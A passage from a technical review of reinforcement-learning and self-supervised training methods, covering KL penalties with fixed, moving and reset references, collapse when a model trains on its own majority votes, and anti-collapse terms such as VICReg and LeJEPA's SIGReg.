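Without a KL penalty, clipping in PPO and GRPO still slows the policy's changes but doesn't determine where the policy ends up. Both methods compare each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the batch, and stop reinforcing the token once the ratio passes a set value. Zhang and Ba used an upper limit of 1.28. At that limit, a good response stops raising a token's probability from 10% once it reaches 12.8%, though updates to other tokens can carry it higher. The next batch starts from the new probability, so the increases compound. At 28% per batch, a token can go from 0.1% to nearly 100% in 28 batches.

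DAPO, a variant of GRPO, relies on clipping in this way. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of training without a reference when the reward is verifiable.

### Limiting speed or distance

Zhang and Ba analyse the lag $\delta$, the difference between the policy's weights and the reference's. Consider one direction in which the weights can move. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the reward, and $\lambda$ the curvature, which measures how strongly a change in the weights affects the policy's outputs. When the lag is small, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$ and its gradient is $\lambda\delta$. One step therefore moves the policy's weights $\theta$ by

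$$\Delta\theta = \alpha g - \alpha\beta\lambda\,\delta$$

The reference also moves toward the policy, so the lag changes to

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (m - \alpha\beta\lambda)\,\delta + \alpha g$$

The factor in brackets determines whether the lag settles. Between 0 and 1, it settles smoothly. Between −1 and 0, it overshoots in alternating directions by less each time. Below −1, the overshoots grow. The direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first, so the condition for stability is

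$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max} < 1 + m$$

At $m = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 1.5$, the factor is −0.51, so each overshoot is about half the size of the last. At $\alpha\beta\lambda = 2.5$, it is −1.51 and training diverges. The limit on $\alpha\beta\lambda$ is 1.99, compared with 2 for a fixed reference, so a slowly moving reference is almost as stable as a fixed one.

With a constant reward gradient, the lag settles at

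$$\delta_* = \frac{\alpha g}{1 - m + \alpha\beta\lambda}$$

From then on the policy and the reference move at the same speed. The reference closes a fraction $1-m$ of the lag at each step, so it moves by $(1-m)\delta_*$. Without a penalty, the policy would move by $\alpha g$. Dividing the first by the second gives the policy's speed as a fraction of its unpenalised speed:

$$\frac{1-m}{1-m+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

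At $m = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.04$, this is 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. The table gives other values for the same $\alpha\beta\lambda$. Distances are in unpenalised steps, so a policy with no penalty covers 1,000 in 1,000 steps.

| $m$ | Steady lag | Steady speed | Distance from the start after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 24.4 | 2.4% | 48 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 20% | 216 |
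| 0.9 | 7.1 | 71% | 716 |

With a fixed reference, the policy stops at a distance of $g/(\beta\lambda)$ from it, where the penalty gradient balances the reward gradient. If the reference moves ($m$ below 1), the policy keeps moving for as long as the reward gradient lasts, and lowering either $m$ or $\beta$ makes it move faster.

Resetting the reference at regular intervals also limits how fast the policy moves. In the same example, the policy can move about 25 steps' distance from each new reference, so resetting every 125 steps gives an average speed of about 20%, the same as with $m = 0.99$. If the developer resets only after checking the model, the policy can move only a limited distance between checks.

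The calculation holds only near the reference and assumes that the gradient and curvature stay constant. It also assumes plain gradient steps. Zhang and Ba trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight, so their learning rate and $\beta$ can't be used directly in the formula. They updated the reference only once every 10 steps, so their $m = 0.99$ corresponds to about 0.999 with an update at every step.

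A moving reference can also make the KL chart misleading, because the charted divergence levels off while the policy keeps moving. At $m = 0.99$ in the table, the lag settles at 20, but after 1,000 steps the policy is 216 from its starting point. KL grows with the square of the distance, so the divergence from the original model would be about 117 times the charted value if the approximation held that far. A developer who lets the reference move should therefore also record the divergence from the original model.

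### Moving references with learned rewards and stored preferences

Ramé and colleagues compared fixed and moving references while training Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, against a learned reward model. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raised the plateau to about −0.46. Without a penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps and they stopped the run. A moving reference with $\beta = 0.1$ let the reward keep rising and gave the best combination of reward and divergence from the starting model. They give $m = 0.99$ in their general settings, but their description of this comparison implies 0.9.

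Some of that gain may be overoptimization, because Ramé and colleagues measured it with the same reward model they trained against. They had no stronger model to use as a gold standard. In separate side-by-side comparisons with Mistral 7B v2, the policy trained with a moving reference and the official Gemma 7B 1.1 release both scored 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better".

The full WARP method scored up to 0.26. It trains several policies, each with its own moving reference, and merges their weights. It then moves the merged weights back toward the round's starting model, usually keeping only 30% of the change, and starts another round from there. Moving the weights back partly restores the limit on distance that a moving reference lacks, although the distance can still grow from round to round.

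Gorbatovski and colleagues report improvements from both moving and reset references, as judged by GPT-4. On dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the moving version won 42.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 32.4%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the moving version won 35.0% and lost 40.6%, while the reset version narrowly beat ordinary DPO. The gains were larger for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Base on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions. Its win rate, adjusted for response length, rose from 18.2% to 27.3% with a moving reference and to 27.7% with resets.

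These experiments don't identify a single best speed. For the smaller models, the best moving references had $m$ between 0.4 and 0.5, so they closed at least half the gap to the current policy at every step and were almost copies of it. Resets worked best every 512 steps, which leaves a much older reference in place most of the time. For Llama, Gorbatovski and colleagues used $m = 0.2$ or a reset every 32 steps.

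Changing the reference may help DPO by restoring the size of its gradient, a benefit that doesn't apply to a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy comes to favour the better response more strongly than the reference does. With $\beta = 0.05$, the gradient's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 once the log-ratio between the two responses has grown by 60 nats. Copying the policy into the reference brings the weight back to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the larger gradient stops the model from shifting probability toward responses unlike either one in the training pair.

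They also compared models at the same KL divergence from the starting model. At large divergences, GPT-4 rated those trained with a changing reference higher for coherence, correctness and helpfulness on 150 prompts. Gao and colleagues had found that adding a fixed penalty didn't change quality at a given divergence. Updating the reference therefore seems to do more than let the model move further from its starting point, at least in DPO.

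### Moving and reset references with verifiable rewards

Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. GRPO with a fixed reference was the baseline:

| Test | Before training | Fixed reference | EMA Policy Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.3% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9% | 65.6% | 68.6% |
| Minerva | 25.6% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
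| AIME 2024 | 30.6% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 27.7% | 29.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6% | 50.8% | 53.9% |

The improvement was consistent but modest, averaging 2.5 percentage points. Zhang and Ba attribute it to the moving reference in their discussion of the results, but in their abstract they credit the OlympiadBench gain to the moving reference and their more accurate KL estimator together. Accuracy with 16 attempts per problem (pass@16) also rose, so higher single-attempt accuracy did not mean solving fewer problems overall.

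The search experiments described earlier measured the effect of each change separately. The moving reference added 3.6 percentage points to average accuracy, and the better estimator added about twice as much. The gain from the moving reference varied widely between sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 19.4% on Bamboogle but only from 27.4% to 27.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A moving reference doesn't guarantee a good result, since WARP, which also uses one, did far worse than GRPO with a fixed reference.

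Of the values of $m$ that Zhang and Ba tested with the better estimator, 0.99 worked best for both forward and reverse KL, with an update every 10 steps, and it also beat a fixed reference. This reference moves far more slowly than the best moving references in TR-DPO, so a value of $m$ that works well for one training method may not work well for another.

The evidence for resets is less direct. In *Scaling Up RL*, extending the first stage of training without a reset led to a sharp drop in performance on competitive programming problems. Performance continued to improve after a reset. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, and several coincided with other changes, such as new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to end, or more samples per question. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

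The penalty was also very small, at $\beta = 0.0001$. If the code had subtracted the KL divergence from the reward, a divergence of 1,000 nats over a response would have lowered the reward by only 0.1. Instead, it used the K3 estimator in the loss, which can occasionally produce gradients much larger than the average. Clearing the optimizer's state may also have helped on its own. A useful comparison would reset the reference in one run, the optimizer in another and both in a third.

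These runs provide little evidence about collapse under self-generated labels, because their rewards came from answer keys or program tests. With those rewards, a policy that gives the same answer to every question earns almost nothing, however close the reference comes to doing the same. Letting the policy move faster then usually helps, because the reward mostly moves it toward correct answers.

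### Conflicting results without a penalty

Several large projects have trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* lists DAPO and DeepCoder, a programming model, among those whose developers argue for removing it. They reason that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning. Lambert's group also settled on no penalty for its terminal agents, as described earlier.

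In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts video, on questions about the sizes and positions of objects. Without a KL penalty, training could easily collapse, and even the reward for following the required answer format fell. A penalty with coefficient $\beta = 0.0001$ prevented this. Liao and colleagues suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to their task.

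Zhang and Ba also needed a small penalty, but on different tasks. They updated all of the model's weights, whereas Liao and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The choice between full training and LoRA therefore doesn't explain why some runs need a penalty.

The starting model may explain part of the disagreement. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that dropping the penalty mainly suits base models, which have had no fine-tuning on examples of good responses. The paper started from a model that could already reason coherently and aimed to preserve that ability.

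Other safeguards can replace the penalty. When the same researchers trained with no penalty or other safeguard, token entropy fell sharply early in the run. A penalty of $\beta = 0.0001$ reduced the fall, as did DAPO's higher upper limit on clipping and an entropy bonus that switched on when needed. Runs that succeed without a KL penalty often use such measures, but they aren't always enough. Zhang and Ba used the higher clipping limit and still needed the penalty.

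In a small experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a sequence and there was no KL penalty. The models trained from scratch, so there was no pretrained model to preserve. The penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) used the policy that generated the current batch as its reference, so it couldn't hold the policy near its starting point. It likely helped by keeping the policy close to that reference during several updates on the same batch.

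This kind of collapse is a failure of optimization, because the policy loses reward it could have earned, but under a consistency reward a policy can collapse by successfully maximizing its reward. The penalties that failed to prevent this in majority-vote training had coefficients of 0.001 to 0.005, 10 to 50 times the value that stabilised Liao and colleagues' runs. A penalty that prevents unstable updates may therefore not stop a policy from settling on a constant answer.

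For a run with verifiable rewards, the test that takes the least compute is to compare $\beta = 0$ with a small value such as 0.0001 or 0.001, using the same clipping limits and data. Because instability can appear late, the comparison should cover a good part of the planned run. If the penalty helps but progress later stalls, a moving reference or a reset is a reasonable next step.

### When the policy supplies its own labels

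A moving reference weakens the penalty for collapse because it comes to assign higher probability to the answers that the policy already gives. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the starting model gives "7" a probability of 0.001. Training on agreement has raised this probability to 0.8, and the next updates would raise it to 0.9. Agreement would then rise by 0.14, from 0.68 to 0.82.

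With the original reference, the change adds 0.87 nats of divergence, so the penalty outweighs the reward gain if $\beta$ is above about 0.16. If the developer has just copied the policy into the reference, the same change adds only 0.037 nats, and $\beta$ would have to exceed about 3.8. With a moving-average reference, the threshold for $\beta$ falls between these two values and approaches 3.8 as the average catches up with the policy.

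The timing of resets matters for the same reason. *Scaling Up RL* used a drop in validation scores as one of the signals for a reset. When a model is trained on its own votes, such a drop may mean that collapse has begun, and copying the current policy would make the damaged model the new reference. The developer should instead return both the policy and the reference to a checkpoint from before the drop.

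If the original reference holds back useful learning, the developer can penalise divergence from two references at once. He and colleagues do this with the starting model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$, the version that wrote the latest batch:

$$\beta\big[\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]$$

They prove that this has the same effect as a single penalty toward a reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\rho}\,\pi_t^{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ sets how much the starting model counts. At $\rho = 0.5$, the move from 80% to 90% in the example adds 0.45 nats, and a $\beta$ of about 0.31 cancels the gain. Even if the current policy gets close to a constant answer, the starting model still contributes half of its original penalty.

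In the local approximation, the policy still stops at a finite distance, $g/(\rho\beta\lambda)$. At $\rho = 0.5$, this is twice the distance with a fixed reference at the same $\beta$. The term for the current policy slows each step but doesn't affect the stopping point.

He and colleagues tested the combination on helpful dialogue with a learned reward. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as judge, the combination won 58.5% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, or 60.4% when they also kept PPO's clipping. They did not test a consistency reward, so a developer using one would still need to choose $\beta$ and $\rho$ by checking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers.

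The choice of reference matters less when a frozen or slow-moving labeller already protects the run from collapse. A developer who trains on the current policy's votes lacks that protection and should keep the starting model as the reference in the KL penalty.

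## Adding a term to the objective that makes collapse costly

If a moving-average target or a KL penalty gives too little protection against collapse, a developer can add a loss term that increases as outputs for different inputs become more similar. Most experience with such terms comes from image encoders.

### From VICReg to LeJEPA

Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun introduced VICReg, an early method of this kind, in 2021. Like BYOL, it pulls the vectors for two views of an image together. It also adds two terms, computed over a batch of images:

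$$V = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max(0,\,1-s_j), \qquad C = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\neq k} c_{jk}^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$ across the batch, and $c_{jk}$ is the covariance of coordinates $j$ and $k$. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, every $s_j$ is 0 and $V$ reaches its maximum of 1. $C$ penalizes a case that $V$ misses, where the encoder copies one number into every coordinate. Two identical coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 give $V = 0$ but $C = 1$. With these terms, VICReg needs no stop-gradient, predictor or moving average.

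But variances and covariances can't rule out every degenerate output. Suppose the first coordinate, $x$, is drawn from a standard normal distribution and a coin flip decides whether the second is $x$ or $-x$. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is 0, so $V$ and $C$ are both zero, yet every point lies on one of two diagonal lines. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use this shape as a test case and prove that matching a fixed number of moments (the mean, the variance and their higher-order equivalents) always leaves some wrong distributions undetected.

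LeJEPA therefore tries to match a whole distribution. Its target is the isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with a standard normal distribution in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this shape minimises the worst-case error when nobody knows which task the vectors will later serve. The term that enforces it, SIGReg, works in three steps:

1. Choose a random direction and project the batch's $N$ vectors onto it, which gives one number $u_n$ per image.
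2. Measure how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution.
3. Average the result over many directions, typically about 1,000, and draw new directions at the next training step.

The measure in the second step is the Epps-Pulley statistic:

$$T = N\int w(t)\,\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} e^{itu_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt$$

The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected numbers, which encodes their whole distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard normal. The weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. Balestriero and LeCun chose this statistic because its gradient stays bounded however extreme the vectors become. The full loss is

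$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the average squared distance between each view's vector and the mean vector of the image's large crops. Gradients flow through both sides of that comparison, and there is no teacher and no predictor.

A constant output makes $L_{\text{pred}}$ zero, so SIGReg has to raise the loss by more than $L_{\text{pred}}$ falls. With the weighting in the published code and a batch of 256, SIGReg averages about 1.06 for Gaussian vectors. It is about 105 when every vector is zero, which is the constant output with the lowest SIGReg value. At the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05, a constant output adds at least about 5.2 to the loss, compared with 0.05 for Gaussian vectors. The prediction term would add only about 1.2 even if the vectors for different views of an image were unrelated, so a constant output would still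 have the higher loss.

Balestriero and LeCun trained without any of the usual safeguards and saw no collapse. They trained about 50 network designs from eight families on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. Their highest reported ImageNet accuracy was 79%. The training loss also became predictive of later accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, or nearly 0.99 after a correction for $\lambda$. Adding a moving average of the encoder still helped one type of network slightly, so it had some value apart from preventing collapse.

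### How weakly the term enforces its target

In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that Balestriero and LeCun's description of LeJEPA as eliminating collapse by construction is too strong. They built batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates each, confined the vectors to a random subspace of 48 or 32 dimensions, and adjusted them to make SIGReg as small as possible. They applied a threshold that 95% of Gaussian batches pass. All of the 48-dimensional batches passed, as did 90% of the 32-dimensional ones.

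The cause is sampling error. If Gaussian vectors occupy only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, their spread differs from one random direction to another, and the variance of that difference is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$ this is 0.010. But estimating a spread from $N$ images also introduces sampling error, with a variance of about $2/N$, or 0.008 for a batch of 256. The two are too similar to tell apart. Using more directions doesn't help, because they are all measured on the same 256 images. Increasing the batch to 1,024 images reduces the variance of the sampling error to 0.002, and at that size SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

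The formula that Das and Chaudhari derive for SIGReg's average value makes it possible to compare partial and complete collapse. These are the values for a batch of 256 with the published weighting, before anyone adjusts the vectors to lower the score:

| Vectors with 64 coordinates | Average SIGReg |
|---|---|
| Gaussian in all 64 dimensions | 1.06 |
| Gaussian in 48 dimensions | 1.4 |
| Gaussian in 32 dimensions | 2.0 |
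| All zero | 105 |

The added term protects strongly against a constant output, but losing half of the dimensions adds only about 0.05 to the loss at $\lambda = 0.05$. An encoder can avoid even that increase by rearranging its vectors within the smaller space. LeJEPA's guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many directions and images, and a training batch is far from that limit.

Trained encoders show the same weakness. On a set of small images, Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions that would be 64 for an isotropic Gaussian. It was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. This is partial collapse by LeJEPA's standard, but it may not be harmful, because Das and Chaudhari also argue that the isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the prediction loss for an image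 is roughly the squared length of its vector times the disagreement between its views, so giving ambiguous images shorter vectors lowers the loss.

To test this, they replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths, the directions and the dependence between the two. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories rose from 78.9% to 80.0%. It rose further, to 81.0%, when they dropped the penalty on dependence and so stopped enforcing part of the assumed distribution. A refined version without that penalty, PolarReg, reached 82.4%.

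A badly built term can encourage collapse. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, fits a Gaussian to the joint vectors for two views and trains the encoder to make those vectors likely under it. If the code estimates the Gaussian's covariance from the same batch, the part of the loss that should pull matching views together becomes a constant. In one dimension, for example, dividing each squared number by the average squared number always gives an average of 1. The only part of the loss that still varies is the logarithm of the spread, which falls without limit as the outputs shrink together. One of Huang's remedies is to learn the Gaussians as separate parameters instead of computing them from each batch.

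### Why text is harder to protect

Encoders like BYOL and JEPA have worked well on images, video and sound, but they haven't become a standard way to train on text. Dinh and Vo (2026) argue in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that hidden words have too many plausible values. The pixels around a hidden part of an image largely determine what is missing, but in "She poured the ___", the missing word could be "tea" or "coffee".

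Suppose the target encoder represents "tea" as +1 and "coffee" as −1, and both are equally likely. The predictor must give a single value, so its best choice is 0, and its average squared error is 1. Training can't reduce that error while the two words keep their positions. If the encoder moves them to +0.1 and −0.1, the error falls to 0.01, but the vectors contain less information. The same kind of irreducible error drove collapse in the one-number model and in the experiments with ambiguous images.

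A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because the moving-average target follows the trained encoder and soon merges the same words.

Dinh and Vo trained an image JEPA on 100,000 images and a text version, T-JEPA, on 100,000 sentences. Both models used a stop-gradient and a moving average with $m = 0.996$. T-JEPA received each sentence with up to five short passages hidden and predicted the target encoder's vectors for the hidden words. The estimated information that the visible words contained about those vectors never rose above 0.35 nats on held-out sentences, while the same estimate for images rose steadily.

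T-JEPA seemed stable for more than 9,000 steps. The effective rank of its vectors on held-out sentences stayed near 4.66, about the same as the image model's final 4.7 to 4.85. Around step 9,340 the held-out loss jumped, and the rank later fell to 1.57. But the measured rank on the training sentences rose to about 500, so a developer who checked only training data would have concluded that the vectors were becoming more varied. At step 9,340, the unpredictable part of the targets was about twice as large for text as for images. It later fell by about 90% because the encoder had squeezed all its vectors together.

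The order of events supports the explanation, since poor predictability came well before the collapse, and the pattern recurred in five runs with different sentences. But the two models also differed in network design and size, and Dinh and Vo chose a learning-rate schedule that delayed the collapse enough to study it. A comparison of several methods trained on the same 3 million sentences is better evidence. Each method either hid 15 to 20% of the words or, in one variant, replaced them with plausible alternatives. Dinh and Vo then froze the encoders and tested them on judging film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

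| Method | Film reviews (chance 50%) | Sentence pairs (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| T-JEPA, hidden words | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| BYOL, hidden words | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| VICReg, hidden words | 63.1% | 43.9% |
| Barlow Twins, hidden words | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| BYOL, replaced words | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| BERT | 81.9% | 59.7% |

Barlow Twins, like VICReg, penalises coordinates that duplicate each other. When words were hidden, both methods stayed above chance, while the two that relied on a moving average fell to chance. When words were replaced instead of hidden, BYOL recovered and scored slightly higher than VICReg. BYOL's protection against collapse therefore depended on how predictable the task was.

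The extra terms prevented total collapse but didn't make the vectors very useful. Every joint-embedding method scored close to zero at finding relevant documents. BERT, which predicts a probability for each possible missing word, did far better on everything. It can give "tea" and "coffee" 50% each, so training doesn't push it to merge them. Dinh and Vo also argue that SIGReg wouldn't solve the problem, because it controls only the overall distribution of the vectors and not how well the context predicts them.

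A language model also gives each answer its own probability, but a consistency reward still pays it to put all that probability on one.

### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* changes the objective so that a policy loses by abandoning an answer that earns a reward. Let the policy give answer $i$ a probability $p_i$, computed by a softmax from a score $z_i$, and let $r_i$ be the answer's reward. Gradient ascent on the expected reward, $\sum_i p_i r_i$, changes each score at the rate

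$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The factor $p_i$ gives a common answer a larger update than a rare one of equal quality. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the scores of the correct answers rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06, and the more common one pulls ahead. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, since the correct answers then earn no more than the average.

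Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the probability of its answer and treats that probability as a constant in the update. The scores then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

In the example, the rates are 0 for the common correct answer, +0.4 for the rarer one and −0.4 for the wrong one. The policy settles where $p_i$ is proportional to $r_i$, so each correct answer gets 50%. These updates are the gradient of $\sum_i r_i \log p_i$, which falls without limit as the probability of any rewarded answer approaches zero.

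The paper's method, IPS-GRPO, estimates each probability from the answer's share of the sampled group. The tests used problems with several valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions that a trained model could produce. Both methods also had a KL penalty toward the pretrained model:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
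| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The estimate is noisy. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the lower limit on the estimated probability. The method also works only when answers repeat often enough to be counted.

These results all rely on an outside check that rewards more than one answer. A majority vote rewards only the most common answer, so making probability proportional to reward puts all the probability on that answer. With GRPO's usual normalisation, inverse probability scaling then has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. If the reward is instead the probability that another sample agrees, dividing by the answer's probability gives every answer a reward of 1, which removes both the pressure toward collapse and the learning signal. A constant answer doesn't score lower than a varied one in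 either case, so inverse probability scaling preserves variety among known good answers but doesn't protect a model that supplies its own labels from collapse.

### Weaker updates from suspicious votes

Two other methods do target majority-vote training. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) build on TTRL, which trains a model on its own votes on the test questions. They find that the share of responses giving the winning answer rises much faster than in training on correct answers. Accuracy stops improving soon after this share reaches its ceiling.

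Their method, DistriTTRL, weights votes by the model's confidence and adds a diversity penalty. The code counts the distinct answers to each question. If the count is at most a tenth of the number of responses, so three or fewer out of 32, the code multiplies the question's update by a small weight:

$$\frac{e^{D_i}}{\sum_k e^{D_k}}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of distinct answers to question $i$ and the sum runs over the batch. In a batch of two questions, one with 2 distinct answers and the other with 8, the weight for the first is about 0.0025, so training on it almost stops.

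The penalty slows the last stage of agreement on a question, but it only delays collapse because a constant answer still earns full reward. It also compares answers to one question at a time, so a policy that drifts toward answering "7" to every question continues to receive full updates until the answers to each question have nearly converged. In a run on 30 competition problems, the share of responses giving the winning answer rose more slowly than under TTRL and levelled off lower. Across five models, the penalty itself raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

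*RESTRAIN* weakens the vote in three ways. It treats every answer the model gives as a possible label and weights each by its share of the votes. When no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, it sets all the rewards to zero and makes every response to that question less likely. It also gives less weight to questions on which a frozen copy of the starting model gave inconsistent answers.

Suppose 10 of 16 responses say "12" and 6 say "15". A majority vote gives "12" an advantage of +0.375 and "15" an advantage of −0.625. If both answers serve as labels, weighted by their shares of the vote, the advantages shrink to +0.094 and −0.156, so the update has the same direction but a quarter of the strength. If all 16 responses say "7", there is only one label, every response earns a reward of 1, and the penalty for weak support doesn't apply. RESTRAIN therefore also leaves the constant answer with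 the best score but makes it harder to reach.

RESTRAIN prevented collapse effectively in the published runs. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with it on DAPO-14k, averaged 51.0% over six tests, compared with 42.2% when trained with TTRL, 43.1% with stored labels from the starting model and 51.4% with correct answers. Nearly half of RESTRAIN's lead over stored labels came from a single science test. TTRL's accuracy began to collapse after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN's stayed stable. Raising RESTRAIN's minimum number of votes from 3 to 5 or 8 lowered accuracy considerably.

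### Penalising the same answer to different questions

None of these language-model methods compares answers across questions, and neither does Mesh Learning, which balances solution methods within each question. A term that did so would be the counterpart of VICReg's variance term. Let $A$ be the probability that two answers to the same question agree, and $X$ the probability that answers to two different questions coincide. The score becomes

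$$S = A - \lambda X$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, and questions whose true answers coincide 2% of the time, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | $A$ | $X$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "7" | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always correct | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Consistently wrong, but varied | 1 | about 0.02 | about 0.99 |
| Picks one of 50 stock answers by the question's length | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

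All four policies would score 1 on agreement alone. The extra term removes the constant answer from the best solutions but doesn't separate the correct policy from the other two. The last policy isn't collapsed in the strict sense, because its answers carry some information about the questions, although that information is useless.

A lower score also doesn't guarantee that training will avoid the constant answer. Suppose the policy says "7" with probability $p$ on every question and otherwise gives the right answer. Ignoring the few true coincidences,

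$$S = (1-\lambda)\,p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the score falls from 1 at $p = 0$ to 0.33 at $p = 2/3$, then rises to 0.5 at $p = 1$. Once "7" has more than two-thirds of the probability, making it more likely raises the score. The constant answer is no longer the best solution but is still a stable one, as it is under a stop-gradient. At $\lambda = 1$, the score falls all the way to 0, so the constant answer is no longer stable, and a correct policy still scores 0.98. At either value, the term has to act before collapse is complete, because identical responses provide no gradient.

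The term can also favour wrong answers when the true answers are unevenly split. If 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", correct answers coincide 58% of the time and score 0.71 at $\lambda = 0.5$. A policy that wrongly switches its answers to a fifth of all the questions from "yes" to "no" has an even split and scores 0.75. A larger $\lambda$ increases the wrong policy's advantage. A developer could instead penalise only coincidences above the expected rate, estimated from a small set of known answers.

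### What the two kinds of protection cost

Both kinds of protection need tuning. Das and Chaudhari found that LeJEPA's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories varied by up to 7.7 percentage points with $\lambda$. But in BYOL, a poor choice of target network or predictor reduced accuracy to chance. An extra term is therefore less risky for a developer who can do only a few trial runs, provided that it measures the right kind of collapse.

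Having to assume a distribution is a drawback that stop-gradients and moving averages avoid, and it may help explain why older methods still lead on some tests. With the same image network and 400 epochs of training, iBOT and DINO, which learn from moving-average teachers, scored 79.8% and 78.2% on ImageNet. PolarReg scored 76.7%, and VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA, scored 75.7%. The methods differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the assumed distribution alone. The risk is more concrete for language models because the true answers may vary much less than the penalty assumes, as in the yes-or-no example.

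Training length matters most for dynamics-based protection. T-JEPA looked healthy for thousands of steps, so a short pilot run would have given false reassurance. Similarly, the stable RESTRAIN run doesn't rule out collapse in a longer one. An extra term that penalizes constant output keeps doing so however long training lasts, and LeJEPA's vectors even used more dimensions as training went on. But the term doesn't limit failures it doesn't measure, such as varied answers that become more consistently wrong.
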